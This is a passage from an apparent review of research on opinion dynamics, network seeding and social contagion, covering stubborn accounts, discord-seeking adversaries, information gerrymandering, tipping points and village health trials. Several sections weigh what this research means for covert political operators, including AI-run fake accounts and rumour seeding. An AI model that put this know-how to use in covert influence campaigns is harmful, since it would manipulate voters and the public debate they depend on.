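So the same account can convert the whole group or barely move it, depending on the anchor. If *b* is the account's weight and *a* is the anchor, the group ends at *b*/(*a* + *b*). With *b* at 0.05, an anchor of 0.01 gives 0.83, an anchor of 0.05 gives 0.5, and an anchor of 0.1 gives 0.33. The right value for the anchor has to come from measuring how strongly people hold on to their starting views on the topic in question, which would be hard to do in a short experiment. In the example, both groups are at 0.05 after one round, and they are at 0.0975 and 0.0725 after two. The large difference appears only if the exposure continues for long enough to show whether opinions level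 off.

Persistent disagreement in the real world doesn't show whether people have anchors either, because in the equations an anchor works exactly like one more stubborn contact who always repeats the person's starting view. A group with no anchors, whose members give a weight of 0.5 to stubborn people at 0, would also end at 0.09. In both cases, a covert account competes with every other fixed influence, and it moves the group all the way to its own position only if there are no others.

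### Where to put a stubborn account

Ghaderi and Srikant's *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012) shows that when a network has several stubborn people, everyone ends at a weighted mix of the stubborn people's opinions. The weights for one person can be found with a random walk that starts at that person and steps from contact to contact until it reaches someone stubborn. At each step, the walk is more likely to move to a contact whom the current person listens to more. Each stubborn person's weight is the probability that the walk ends at them. Positions with many contacts seem to be good places for stubborn people, because many of these walks pass through them.

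In *Message passing optimization of Harmonic Influence Centrality* (2013), Vassio and colleagues used the same mathematics to measure a person's influence. A person's harmonic influence centrality is how far the average opinion would move if that person's opinion switched from 0 to 1 and stayed there.

*Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents Under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Hunter and Zaman, 2018) applied these ideas to 104,755 Twitter users who discussed Brexit and 40,456 who discussed France's Gilets Jaunes protests. In the model, an operator runs one account that always expresses opinion 1 and chooses which users follow it. Hunter and Zaman took the follower ties and posting rates from Twitter, scored the tweets with a neural network, and classed users as stubborn if their average score was within 0.1 of either extreme.

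Raising the average opinion has diminishing returns in this model, so the guarantee for greedy selection also applies here. There is no such guarantee for maximizing the number of people past 0.5, but greedy selection still did better than targeting users by follower count or posting rate. With 100 targets, the account moved 1,197 people past 0.5 in the Brexit network and 403 in the French network, or about 1.5% and 1% of the users who were not stubborn. Hunter and Zaman suspect that the Brexit network was easier because it had more people left to move. Only 7% of its non-stubborn users began above 0.5, compared with 74% in the French network.

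That would be a lot to achieve with 100 followers, but the result is calculated, and no real user ever saw the account. The model assumes that the targets follow the account and take its posts as seriously as anyone else's. A user who goes from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as moved. Most importantly, only stubborn users are anchored to their starting opinions, so a user who starts at 0.15 is as persuadable in the long run as one who starts at 0.5.

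Hunter and Zaman let people become more stubborn with time. They prove that, unlike with an anchor, people's starting views don't affect the final result as long as their openness doesn't shrink too fast. Their model covers the case where a person's opinion is the average of every post they have read. Suppose everyone in the earlier group has already read 1,000 posts, all at 0, when the covert account arrives and starts supplying one post in twenty. After another 1,000 posts, the group is at about 0.03. It will still end at 1, but getting to 0.5 takes about a billion posts per person. That end state is too far away to matter to an operator or to anyone worried about the operator.

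### An adversary who wants disagreement

Some influence operations seem to aim more to create discord than to promote any particular view. *Network disruption* (Chen and Rácz, 2020) models an adversary who takes over *k* accounts in a Friedkin–Johnsen network and changes their starting views. To avoid suspicion, the accounts otherwise behave as before, and their views still shift in response to their friends' views.

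A step in their proofs shows that when ties are mutual and everyone's anchor is equally strong relative to their ties, the average final opinion equals the average starting view. Taking over an account can therefore shift the sum of everyone's opinions by at most 1, wherever the account is in the network.

The star network from the previous section, where nine people know only the hub, shows how this works. Suppose all starting views are 0 and each tie counts as much as the anchor. If the adversary changes the hub's starting view to 1, the hub ends at 0.18 and the other nine at 0.09 each. If the adversary changes one of the nine instead, that person ends at 0.55, the hub at 0.09 and the other eight at about 0.05 each. In both cases, the final opinions add up to 1. The hub influences more people, but those nine people also pull its opinion back toward 0.

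An account's position in the network starts to affect the average opinion once the account stops responding to its friends. If the hub stays at 1 whatever its friends say, it moves each of the other nine accounts to 0.5, a total of 4.5. If one of those nine stays at 1 instead, it moves all the others by only 0.83 in total. A well-connected position is therefore most useful to an account that influences others without being influenced by them. It gives a hijacked hub no extra effect on the average opinion if the hub still responds to its friends normally. Follower networks are closer to the case of the unresponsive account, because influence in them can run one way.

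An adversary who wants discord tries to raise disagreement or polarization rather than shift the average opinion. Chen and Rácz define disagreement as the sum, over all ties, of the squared difference between the two people's opinions, weighted by the strength of the tie. They define polarization as the sum of everyone's squared distance from the average opinion. They prove that the adversary should always push an account's opinion to 0 or 1 rather than to a value in between, and that *k* accounts can raise polarization by at most 3*k*.

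They then ran the model on two small real networks. Among 548 Twitter users who discussed an election in Delhi, hijacking 20 accounts raised disagreement more than fourfold and polarization about eightfold. Among 556 Reddit users, both rose roughly tenfold. These multiples are large partly because there was little discord to begin with. In the Twitter network, the typical distance from the average opinion, including the hijacked accounts, rose from about 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

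The adversary could often do nearly as well as greedy selection by picking people with opinions near the average and pushing them to an extreme, and it didn't need a map of the network to find them. In networks without hubs or communities, picking the people with the most ties was only slightly better than picking people at random. But in networks with two communities with opposing views, pushing people to a random extreme sometimes reduced polarization, so the adversary had to know which way to push.

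Returns do not always diminish as the adversary targets more accounts. If two friends both start at 0.5 and the adversary pushes one of them to 0, disagreement rises from 0 to 1/36. Pushing the other to 1 raises it to 4/36, so the second account adds three times as much as the first. The usual guarantee for greedy selection therefore does not hold. *Adversaries with Limited Information in the Friedkin–Johnsen Model* (2023) proves that finding the best accounts is NP-hard, as Chen and Rácz had conjectured. The same paper gives a method for an adversary who knows the network but not anyone's opinions. It comes within a constant factor of what a fully informed method achieves, if the network isn't already very divided.

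Gaitonde and colleagues ask which networks are vulnerable. The adversary tries to create disagreement between connected people, but their connections also pull their opinions together. If people hardly listen to each other, the adversary does best by setting close contacts against one another. If they listen a lot, those differences vanish quickly, so the adversary does better by setting whole communities against each other, since few ties join them.

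The adversary's problem usually gets easier when opinions form in one network and disagreement matters in another. For example, neighbours may get their politics from online communities that have little contact with each other. Each community can then agree internally, so nothing online reduces the difference between the neighbours, and they quarrel. Gaitonde and colleagues prove that the adversary gains a lot when the two networks divide people along very different lines. They think this helps to explain why outside actors have managed to sow discord online. That explanation depends on the adversary being able to change people's starting views, which is the hard part and which the proof assumes. They also show how a defender can efficiently work out whom to make harder to influence, for example by teaching people to recognise fake news.

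### Information gerrymandering

An adversary might also change what people believe about others' opinions, rather than the opinions themselves. *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 2,520 people in an online voting game. Each game had two parties of 12 players. For four minutes, players saw a poll of how a few others intended to vote and could change their own intended vote. They earned the most if their own party got more than 60% of the vote, a quarter as much if the other party did, and nothing if neither did. A player who expected their party to lose therefore had a reason to vote for the other one.

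In ordinary gerrymandering, a party draws voting districts so that its opponents waste votes. In information gerrymandering, the structure of the network makes one party waste its influence. Suppose 24 players are split equally between a purple party and a yellow party. Each player sees six others and is seen by six others, so nobody has more influence than anyone else. Six purple players see only purple players. The other 18 players, six of them purple, each see four yellow and two purple players. Three quarters of the players therefore see a poll in which yellow is winning with 67%, although the parties are the same size. Half of purple's influence goes to six of its own members, who already support it.

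Stewart and colleagues measure such networks by their influence gap, the difference between the two parties' average scores. A player's score is their own party's share of their poll if that share is at least half, and otherwise minus the other party's share. Yellow players in the example average 0.67 and purple players 0.17, a gap of 0.5. The experiment's gerrymandered games had the same gap. In other games, the researchers left the players' polls less lopsided but added six bots that never changed their vote.

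| Arrangement | Mean vote share of the favoured party (or of yellow, if neither) | Games in which either party won |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced polls | 48% | 55% |
| One party gerrymanders | 57% | 45% |
| One party has well-placed bots | 53% | 18% |
| Both parties gerrymander | 51% | 15% |
| Both parties have bots | 50% | 0% |

The gerrymandering party also won more often than its opponent, by a statistically significant margin. The party with bots had a significantly higher vote share than its opponent but did not win significantly more often. The bots' biggest effect was deadlock, which is more useful to an operator who wants to prevent a decision than to one who wants to win.

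This is good evidence that the arrangement of a network can change a group's decision, because the researchers varied the arrangement and real people responded. It is weaker evidence about elections. The players had no attachment to yellow or purple, knew nothing except the poll, and lost money by holding out. The six bots also made up a quarter of the group. MIT News' *How “information gerrymandering” influences voters* reports that about half of the players voted for the other party when it looked likely to win. A voter in a national election gets no reward for joining the winning side, so the game is more like a committee that has to reach a decision.

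Stewart and colleagues also found influence gaps in real networks, including networks of lawmakers who sponsored bills together in six of eight European legislative chambers. But sponsoring a bill together is only a rough sign of who influences whose vote. *On the graph theory of majority illusions* connects the game to the wider phenomenon of majority illusion, in which many people see a majority among their contacts that doesn't exist in the whole group. Deciding whether a given network allows most people to be under this illusion is NP-complete, so the perfect arrangement may be infeasible to find in a large network. But an operator doesn't need the perfect arrangement. In Stewart and colleagues' simulations, sizeable gaps arose even when they assigned people to parties at random.

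### Seeding when people need reinforcement

A false majority works because people respond to several contacts at once, which also distinguishes complex from simple contagion. For example, suppose 20 people stand in a circle, each knows the two nearest people on either side, and each will join a protest once two contacts have joined. If an organiser recruits two people next to each other, their neighbours join, then the next people along, until everyone has joined. If the organiser recruits two people on opposite sides of the circle, nobody else joins. In a simple contagion, where one contact is enough, recruiting people on opposite sides would work better because the message would spread faster.

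Hubs lose some of their value for a similar reason. If people join once 40% of their contacts have, someone with five contacts needs two of them to join first, while someone with 100 contacts needs 40, so the hub joins late. Recruiting the hub directly avoids that delay, but its contacts still need others to join before they do.

Jackson and Storms (2017), in *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks*, turn this into a method for seeding. They put two people in the same community if they would act alike in every stable pattern of behaviour that the network allows. A campaign can use these communities to decide where to place seeds and how many to place there. They report that seeding this way significantly outperforms random seeding when people have thresholds.

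Anshelevich, Hate and Magdon-Ismail (2013), in *Seeding Influential Nodes in Non-Submodular Models of Information Diffusion*, model the spread of an evacuation warning. People in the model consider how far they trust each source and may ask friends for confirmation before they act. Because adding seeds doesn't bring diminishing returns in this model, they generate candidate seed sets from many versions of a simpler model in which seed selection has a performance guarantee, then keep the set that does best in the full model. This method beat both random and high-degree seeding in simulations, including one of the network in San Diego during the 2007 fires.

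*Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (Wan, Riedl and Lazer, 2024) shows that long ties, which join distant parts of a network, are useless for complex contagions only if the threshold is strict. In the paper's model, each exposure persuades someone with probability *p*<sub>1</sub> until they have heard from a set number of different contacts, and with a higher probability *p*<sub>2</sub> after that. The paper compares clustered networks, where a person's contacts tend to know each other, with random ones, where they mostly don't.

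Suppose everyone has six contacts, reinforcement starts at three, and the seeds are a person and two of their contacts. In a random network, the seeds reach 14 people in the first round, each of whom hears from one seed. In a clustered network, they can reach as few as six, but several of those hear from more than one. If *p*<sub>1</sub> is 0, none of the 14 adopts. If it is 0.2, almost three adopt on average before any reinforcement. Clustered networks beat random ones by a margin of 5% in at most 22% of the combinations of *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> that Wan and colleagues tried. That share was smaller when people stayed influential for longer or had more contacts. Clustering helped most when a single contact almost never persuaded anyone and several almost always did.

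The seeds in these simulations always know each other, so the results don't show how scattered seeds would perform. They do suggest that a campaign could reasonably start with a cluster and still rely on long ties later. For political opinions, *p*<sub>1</sub> is probably low but not 0, since some people change their minds after one conversation. How low it is matters more than whether we call the process simple or complex.

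Some evidence suggests that real behaviour spreads through reinforcement. Sprague and House (2017), in *Evidence for complex contagion models of social contagion from observational data*, fitted simple and complex contagion models to Google searches for 26 photo fads, such as planking (lying rigidly across objects). The complex model fitted significantly better for 22 of them. With settings from an earlier drinking fad, it also correctly predicted the week in which the Ice Bucket Challenge would peak. But the data are weekly search totals, which don't show who saw what from whom. A burst of news coverage could also cause a sudden rise in searches, and joining a photo fad is very different from changing one's political views.

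### Committed minorities and tipping points

If people follow whatever most of their contacts do, a group can stay with one convention for a long time and then switch quickly. *The emergence of consensus*, a review of the theory, notes that researchers attribute changes as different as slang and revolutions to groups that began small. Estimates of the minority needed to cause a switch ranged from 10% to 40% of the population, and no experiment had established which was right.

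In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) ran that experiment with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the players met in random pairs and each typed a name for a picture of a face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added varying numbers of confederates who always used a different name.

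In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end, and the occasional player who switched eventually went back. In the five groups with 25% to 31% confederates, between 72% and 100% of the other players adopted it. One of the groups that failed to switch had just one confederate fewer than the successful group it was matched with.

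Their model explains why a quarter can be enough. Players choose the name that has been most common among their recent partners, and a memory of about 12 rounds fits their choices well. If 15% of partners use the new name, the chance that more than half of a player's last 12 partners used it is about 0.07%. At 25%, the chance is about 1.4%, twenty times higher. Each player who switches makes the new name more common for everybody else, so above a certain threshold, switches lead to more switches. In the model, that threshold is about 24% for large groups.

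Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal number. Players had no reason to prefer one name over another except that matching paid, whereas people may be emotionally committed to the way they do things. When the researchers gave the players in their model a bias toward the established name, the minority needed was only slightly larger, but that is again a calculation. A later experiment, *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking*, put bots as the committed minority into groups of 12, and its results suggest that the spread of a change depends on how reluctant people are to switch and how keen they are to follow a trend. (Other researchers have looked for tipping among language-model agents.)

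The 2018 experiment also can't show where in a network to place a committed minority, only how large it needs to be. As Centola and colleagues explain in their supplementary material, everyone in a group could meet everyone else, so there were no central or peripheral positions.

No covert operation could come close to making up a quarter of a country, but one might make up a quarter of an online forum. Suppose the 25% figure applied to forums, and an operator had 60 fake accounts and a choice of ten forums with 90 active members each. Six accounts in every forum would make up about 6% of each and probably achieve almost nothing. Thirty accounts in each of two forums would make up 25% of each. Truong and colleagues' simulation favoured spreading the accounts out, but it had no thresholds for changing anyone's behaviour. An operator who doesn't know which model fits the audience can't tell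 whether to spread the accounts out or concentrate them.

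## Field experiments on seeding in villages and schools

Field experiments can show which seeds work best among real people, at least for the behaviour they test. Researchers randomly assign villages to different methods of choosing seeds and later measure how many people have changed their behaviour. Most of these trials concern health in rural areas, where villages are isolated enough to serve as separate tests.

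### Vitamins and chlorine in Honduras

*Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change* (Kim, Hwong and colleagues, 2015) describes what was, to the researchers' knowledge, the first field trial of one-hop targeting, with 5,773 people in 32 Honduran villages. The researchers introduced multivitamins and chlorine for purifying water, each through 5% of the people in a village. For each product, nine villages had random seeds, nine had the people most often named as contacts, and nine had one-hop seeds. Villages that got both products had a different method for each.

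Every seed received the product, some instruction and four tickets to give to people outside their household. Recipients could exchange a ticket and a small fee for the same product at a local shop, and they then got four more tickets to pass on. The main outcome was the share of available tickets that people redeemed.

| Seeds | Vitamin tickets redeemed | Chlorine tickets redeemed |
|---|---|---|
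| One-hop (friends of random villagers) | 74.3% | 54.5% |
| Random villagers | 66.2% | 55.6% |
| Most-named villagers | 61.0% | 55.9% |

One-hop targeting beat random seeding by 8 percentage points for vitamins, but the differences for chlorine could have been due to chance. Seeding the most popular villagers worked worst for vitamins. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because popular people tend to be friends with each other, so their efforts overlap.

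The paper attributes the difference in results to how much each product required of people. Villagers already thought well of vitamins but found them expensive and hard to get. Chlorine was cheap and familiar, but people used it for laundry, and purifying water with it takes several steps. Vitamins may therefore have spread as a simple contagion, while chlorine needed reinforcement. This is plausible, but with only two products, any other difference between them could also explain the result.

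The trial also could not test the main theoretical advantage of well-connected seeds, which is that they can tell more people, because every seed had four tickets regardless of how many friends they had. One-hop seeds must have done better for some other reason, perhaps because they were more convincing or chose keener recipients. Their advantage was statistically significant only for the tickets they handed out themselves, not for those their recipients passed on.

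### 176 villages and 117 outcomes

*Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments* (Airoldi and Christakis, 2024) describes a later and much larger trial by the same research group, covering 24,702 people in 176 villages in another part of Honduras. Health workers visited chosen households every month for 22 months to teach them about pregnancy, birth and the care of small children. Villages differed in the share of households that the researchers chose (0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 75 or 100%) and in whether they chose them at random or by one-hop targeting. Each of the 16 combinations had 11 villages.

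*Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025), a later paper on the same villages, explains how households were selected. If 20% of households in a village of 37 were to be targeted, random targeting meant drawing seven households and visiting them. One-hop targeting also began by drawing seven households, but the team then picked a random member of each and visited the household of one of that person's contacts instead.

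The researchers measured 117 outcomes among all participating villagers, whether or not they had received visits. Of these, 68 concerned knowledge, 44 practices and five attitudes. The visits directly and significantly affected visited households on 33 outcomes, and significantly affected unvisited households through spillover on 18. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would make about six of 117 outcomes look significant, so it would not explain all 18 spillovers.

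That count is uncertain, however, because elsewhere in the article Airoldi and Christakis report 49 outcomes with significant spillovers, only 13 of which also had a significant direct effect. The small overlap is odd, because people can't pass on what they haven't learned. One innocent explanation is that neighbours learned as much as the visited households, so comparing the two groups showed no difference.

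Oles, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, analysed the 99 villages that had randomly chosen seeds or no visits. They found significant spillovers for only two outcomes, fathers holding their babies and parents treating diarrhoea with zinc, and call most of their spillover estimates negligible. They averaged across villages where different shares of households were visited, which could hide spillovers that occur only at some shares. Even so, spillovers were probably real for some outcomes and small or absent for most.

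Airoldi and Christakis compared the two ways of choosing households by estimating how many households the health workers had to visit to match the results in villages where they visited everyone. For example, 95.1% of people in those villages believed that a father should accompany the mother to prenatal care. Random targeting came close to this with 39% of households, and one-hop targeting with 32%. In an average village of 57 households, that is a difference of about four households.

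One-hop targeting was significantly more efficient for 34 of the 117 outcomes, with an average saving of 7.4% of households. When the researchers counted a household as treated only if it had received at least 15 visits, one-hop targeting was more efficient for 93 outcomes, but the average saving fell to 2.9%. The average saving was about 1.5%, or less than one household in an average village, among people who received no visits, the group that matters most for network targeting. Airoldi and Christakis report that the benefit was larger when health workers visited only a small share of the village.

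"Matching" is a weak standard because it only means that the researchers could not detect a difference, and they describe their data as noisy. If visits don't change an outcome, visiting any share of households will match visiting all of them. In their most striking example, about 98% of people believed that a woman should be at least 18 when she has her first child, whether 32% of households were visited or all of them. But a later paper from the same project reports that 96% of participants already held this belief before the visits began.

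### What spread, and how far

Airoldi and Christakis expected uptake to follow an S-shaped curve as the share of visited households rose. People who learn about a practice hesitate when few of their neighbours have adopted it. Past some critical share, adopters encourage one another and each extra visit achieves more, until few willing people are left. One-hop targeting should reach the steep part of the curve with fewer visits. This threshold applies to a whole village, whereas models of complex contagion give each person a threshold, but personal thresholds could produce the village one.

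In the trial, the share of households needed varied by outcome. Visiting a larger share of the village improved practices more than knowledge, which fits the idea that practices need reinforcement. It is less clear whether easy or hard outcomes gained more, because Airoldi and Christakis give opposite answers in their text and in a figure caption. The trial also can't locate a tipping point precisely, because it tested only eight shares, with 11 villages per combination.

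They conclude that knowledge spreads more readily than practice. A fact, such as a danger sign in pregnancy, may spread as a simple contagion, whereas giving birth in a clinic can go against family custom and so need reinforcement. Oles and colleagues found that the visits themselves seemed to change knowledge more than practice, so seeds had more knowledge to pass on. Some practices also depend on clinics and supplies.

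The comparison of seeding methods gives this conclusion little support. One-hop targeting was more efficient for 20 of the 68 knowledge outcomes and 13 of the 44 practices, just under 30% of each, and the average savings were similar. Practices are also harder to measure. In the villages that Oles and colleagues studied, anyone could answer a question about newborn care, but only 630 parents in the final survey had had a child since the visits ended. Some practices may therefore have spread without the survey detecting it, because there were too few births.

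One-hop targeting tended to have a larger advantage for outcomes that changed easily, but the correlation was only 0.20. For example, the share of people who knew that babies need only breast milk for their first six months was 29.5% in villages with no visits and 50.7% in villages where health workers visited everyone. The shares for the use of zinc to treat diarrhoea were closer, at 68.7% and 75.5%.

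The researchers tested how far effects travelled by checking whether their statistical models improved when they allowed for influence from more distant households. Of the 44 practices, 11 showed a significant spillover from households one tie away and 10 from households two or more ties away. Chance would produce about two of each. The effects weakened with distance but reached friends of friends, which Kim and colleagues had been unable to establish.

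### Whether the knowledge lasted

In *Countering the Forgetting of Novel Health Information with 'Social Boosting'*, Krishna and Christakis (2025) examined what 3,910 people the health workers had taught still knew in 2019, at least four months after the visits ended. Their cleanest test used two riddles taught during the visits, with the answers "umbilical cord" and "zinc". Villagers had never heard these riddles before the visits, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the visits, directly or through someone else.

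People with more friends remembered more. Krishna and Christakis report that each additional friend was associated with a roughly 30% higher chance of solving a riddle. That figure may be too high. Their model's estimate for age is implausibly large if it refers to a single year, so the estimate for friends may also refer to more than one friend. The visits improved knowledge about folic acid more among people with three or more friends (about 11%) than among those with at most two (about 6%).

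The researchers call this "social boosting" and suggest that people remember a lesson better when they can talk it over. But they recorded friendships, not conversations. Friendships also weren't randomly assigned, and sociable people may differ from others in ways that the researchers could not adjust for.

The study also covers only people whom health workers taught directly, whereas network targeting depends more on what people remember after hearing something second-hand. The main trial measured spillovers in the same 2019 survey, so some second-hand effects were present months after the last visit. But the visits had gone on for almost two years, so untaught neighbours may have heard the advice many times and quite recently. A political campaign that reaches someone once, a few months before a vote, can't count on the same result.

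### Gossips, farmers and popular students

One-hop targeting takes any friend a person names, whereas *Using Gossips to Spread Information* (Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2019) tested asking people who would be good at spreading news. In the first of two Indian trials, the researchers told selected people in 213 villages in Karnataka about a chance to get a free phone or money. In 71 villages, these seeds were nominated by 15 random households per village, according to *Using Social Networks to Spread Word-of-Mouth Information Campaigns in Rural India*, a summary from J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials. In the other villages, the seeds were elders or random villagers.

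The researchers counted incoming calls and found that the news spread more widely from the nominees than from randomly chosen people. In a second trial, they gave news of monthly immunisation camps to seeds in 521 villages in Haryana, and nominees did better there too. Chin, Eckles and Ugander (2020), in *Evaluating stochastic seeding strategies in networks*, caution that the estimates from both trials have very wide confidence intervals.

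A few short conversations may therefore replace a costly survey of the whole network. An AI system that already talks to many people could ask the same question. But the first trial measured only whether people heard some welcome news and acted on it, which didn't require anyone to change their mind.

Adopting a new farming method requires more of people. In Malawi, Beaman and colleagues compared four rules for choosing seeds across 200 villages and found that central seeds helped to spread a new technology. Chin and colleagues point out that each rule picked one fixed set of seeds per village. The trial can therefore compare the four rules with each other, but it can't show how random or one-hop seeds would have done.

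The best evidence on social norms comes from American schools. In *Changing climates of conflict*, Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow (2016) studied 56 middle schools in New Jersey. In each of 28 schools, they invited 20 to 32 randomly chosen students to join a programme that encouraged them to take a public stand against bullying and other conflict. Chin and colleagues report that the programme reduced conflict more where more of these students were "social referents", the 10% whom schoolmates named most often. Because chance largely determined how many referents were invited in each school, this is stronger evidence than an ordinary correlation.

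So the most popular people were good seeds in New Jersey but poor ones in Honduras. Perhaps popular students matter more for spreading a norm because everyone can see what they do, whereas anyone can hand over a ticket for vitamins. *Friendship paradoxes in networks* (2026) describes a simulation of teenage drinking that agrees with the school result, using a model that researchers fitted to data on 4,819 students in 28 American school cohorts. Targeting popular students or those who link different groups lowered drinking in the model more than random targeting did, while three strategies that recruited students through their friends brought no significant improvement.

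### The statistical critique

Chin and colleagues argue that the evidence for one-hop targeting is weaker than the number of participants suggests. Kim and colleagues studied 5,773 people, but people in the same village influence one another, which is what the trial set out to measure. If one enthusiastic shopkeeper persuaded a whole village to redeem its tickets, a single chance event would add many redemptions to the total. The true sample may be as small as 32 villages. Kim and colleagues also fitted a model that allowed for differences between villages. In that model, people still redeemed the first round of vitamin tickets faster under one-hop targeting than under random seeding, but the estimate was much less certain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.5 times as fast.

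Their other objection is that the two methods often pick similar people. Eight villages had one-hop seeds for one product and random seeds for the other. In three of them, the random seeds were better connected on average. Comparing villages only by method doesn't account for this, which makes any difference between the methods harder to detect.

One proposal is to weight each village by how likely each method was to choose the seeds that village had. Suppose ten villages each have ten people arranged in a star, with one hub whom everyone else knows, and researchers seed one random person in each. In one village the seed is the hub, and 80% of people adopt. In the other nine, 20% adopt. The average under random seeding is 26%. One-hop targeting, which seeds a random contact of a random person, would pick the hub nine times out of ten, so the village with the seeded hub gets nine tenths of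 the weight, and the estimate for one-hop targeting is 74%. This estimate doesn't require any village to have used one-hop targeting, but it depends almost entirely on one village.

In simulated trials that used both methods, the weighting improved precision as much as having 2.7 to 5 times as many villages would. Chin and colleagues then applied the weighting to two real experiments that had used random seeds.

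The first was a trial in rural China by Cai and colleagues, who gave some farmers an intensive information session about crop insurance and recorded how many people in each village bought it. About 45% did in the 150 villages that Chin and colleagues analysed. Chin and colleagues estimate that one-hop seeds would have lowered this by 4.4 percentage points, but a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten even if the choice of seeds made no difference. In 67 villages the seeds included someone whom nobody had named, so one-hop targeting could not have chosen those sets, and the one-hop estimate is only about as reliable as one from 29 villages.

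The second was the New Jersey trial. Administrators in the 28 schools with the programme reported an average of 0.15 conflicts per student, and the estimate for one-hop seeds is 0.25. Again, chance alone would produce such a result nearly one time in ten. The estimate is very fragile, because a single school accounts for about two thirds of it under Chin and colleagues' weights.

These results are too uncertain to show that one-hop targeting backfires, but they are a good reason not to assume that it works. Chin and colleagues had expected it to help in both settings. They suggest that the surveys may have recorded the wrong relationships, since people do not always take advice from the friends they name. Well-connected people may also be harder to persuade. Or the behaviour may spread only when seeds actively talk about it. Its spread would then depend on how many people the seeds talk to,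 and someone named by many others does not necessarily talk to many people.

### What the larger trial answers

The 2024 trial addresses part of this critique. It had 176 villages instead of 32, and *Exploiting social influence to magnify population-level behaviour change* (Shakya, Stafford and colleagues, 2017) set out its design almost two years before the final survey began. Separate teams delivered the advice and collected the data, and the data collectors did not know which households had received visits. The researchers also tested all 117 outcomes together, which guards against picking out a few results that arose by chance, and rejected the hypothesis that one-hop and random targeting had the same effect on all of them.

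In 44 of the villages, health workers visited either nobody or everybody, so those villages can't be used to compare the two methods. That leaves only 66 villages per method, divided among six groups that differed in the share of households visited. Where that share was 75%, the two methods must have chosen largely the same households.

Chin and colleagues had predicted that the planned analysis would be less precise than it could be, and noted that their weighting could be applied afterwards. The main results in the 2024 article compare groups of villages without this weighting. Outsiders can't easily apply it themselves, because the public dataset, *Village-level data for the Honduras 176 RCT* (2024), contains only averages over the 11 villages in each combination, though the researchers offer more detailed data on request. One-hop targeting fairly likely helped with some outcomes in Honduras,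 but the size of the benefit is still uncertain and probably small.

### From health advice to politics

The Honduran programme had the support of village leaders and the health ministry. People knew who was giving the advice, which was meant to benefit their families, and no rival campaign told them to ignore it. A covert political campaign would have few of these advantages.

Winning over seeds would probably be harder. Health workers planned up to 22 visits of one to two hours each, and still had a significant direct effect on only 33 of 117 outcomes. An AI system could hold that many conversations, but few people would sit through 22 of them about a tax. Kim and colleagues also openly asked their seeds to pass the message on and gave them tickets to help them do it. An operator hiding a campaign can't be so direct without raising suspicion.

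The next step, when the seed tells friends, may resemble the trials more closely. A seed who sincerely believes a message passes it on as a friend, whoever planted it. But the friends respond differently when the message is political, because some of them will already disagree and will hear the opposite from other people.

The trials give some evidence of how resistance affects targeting. One-hop targeting helped with vitamins but not with chlorine, and its advantage in the larger trial was weaker for outcomes that were hard to change. Krishna and Christakis found that having more friends did not help people retain the lesson that a pregnant woman should get help with housework. They suggest that friends may have reinforced existing views about what men and women should do. Only five of the 117 outcomes were attitudes, so there is little direct evidence about opinions. The school trial came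 closest to testing a contested norm, but it took place openly, among children who saw each other every day.

Some political messages don't ask people to change their minds. A rumour about a candidate or a false date for a vote is more like news of a free phone, because hearing it once may be enough. The trials are probably a reasonable guide to how such messages spread, though they are a much poorer guide to whether messages passed through a network can change how people vote. The people whom villagers name as good at spreading news would presumably spread a rumour well too.

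Isolated villages also keep spillovers inside the population that researchers measure. In a city, a seed's friends may live in other constituencies or be unable to vote, so some of the influence would not help anyone trying to win a particular seat.

Skipping four households in a village saves a health ministry up to 88 home visits. The same saving is worth much less to an AI operator because extra seeds cost it little.

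## Experiments and records from social media

Platforms record what millions of people post and when. These records cover far more people than any village trial, and much of the behaviour in them is political. But when someone does the same thing a friend did earlier, the friend didn't necessarily influence them.

### Why records of spread mislead

Similar people tend to become friends, which researchers call homophily. Suppose half the people in a town are runners, and 80% of everyone's friends belong to their own half. When a new running watch comes out, half of the runners buy it, each deciding alone, and nobody else does. A buyer's friend then has a 40% chance of having bought the watch too, compared with 20% for a non-buyer's friend. A friend's purchase would appear to double the chance of buying, although nobody influenced anybody. If the shop also ran a big advertisement one weekend,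 the purchases would cluster in time and look even more like a contagion.

Sprague and House cite an earlier study of a social media app in which homophily could account for at least half of the adoptions. Newer data suggest that the problem can be much worse. In *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2025) followed 276,431 academics on Twitter (now X), 18% of whom opened an account on its rival Bluesky by December 2024. When a Brazilian court suspended X in August 2024, Brazilian academics moved in large numbers for a reason unrelated to their foreign contacts. The researchers could therefore compare foreigners with many Brazilian contacts to those with few or none. They also matched people whose contacts had just moved with similar people whose contacts had not.

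Naive comparisons exaggerated influence roughly tenfold. In the corrected estimate, a contact's move about doubled a person's chance of moving within a day, and the effect faded within a week. The overall rate of moving, 18% over two years, averages about 0.025% a day. At that rate, even a full week of doubled chances would add fewer than one new account for every 500 people exposed.

Quelle and colleagues also found that simple contagion was the main mechanism, unlike in the photo fads that Sprague and House studied. They explain that people could keep both accounts, so nobody had to wait for their friends to move first. Hedging this way is harder for someone who publicly changes sides on a political question.

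### Votes that friends brought

Friends also tend to vote or abstain together. *Yahtzee*, a paper on matching Facebook accounts to voting records, notes that this may reflect homophily, influence or both. An experiment can separate the two by randomly assigning whose friends receive a message.

In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) report an experiment run on Facebook on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. Facebook showed 60 million adults a banner that encouraged them to vote, with an "I Voted" button and the faces of up to six friends who had already clicked it. About 600,000 people saw the banner without the faces, and another 600,000 saw no banner. The researchers then checked public voting records for 6.3 million users.

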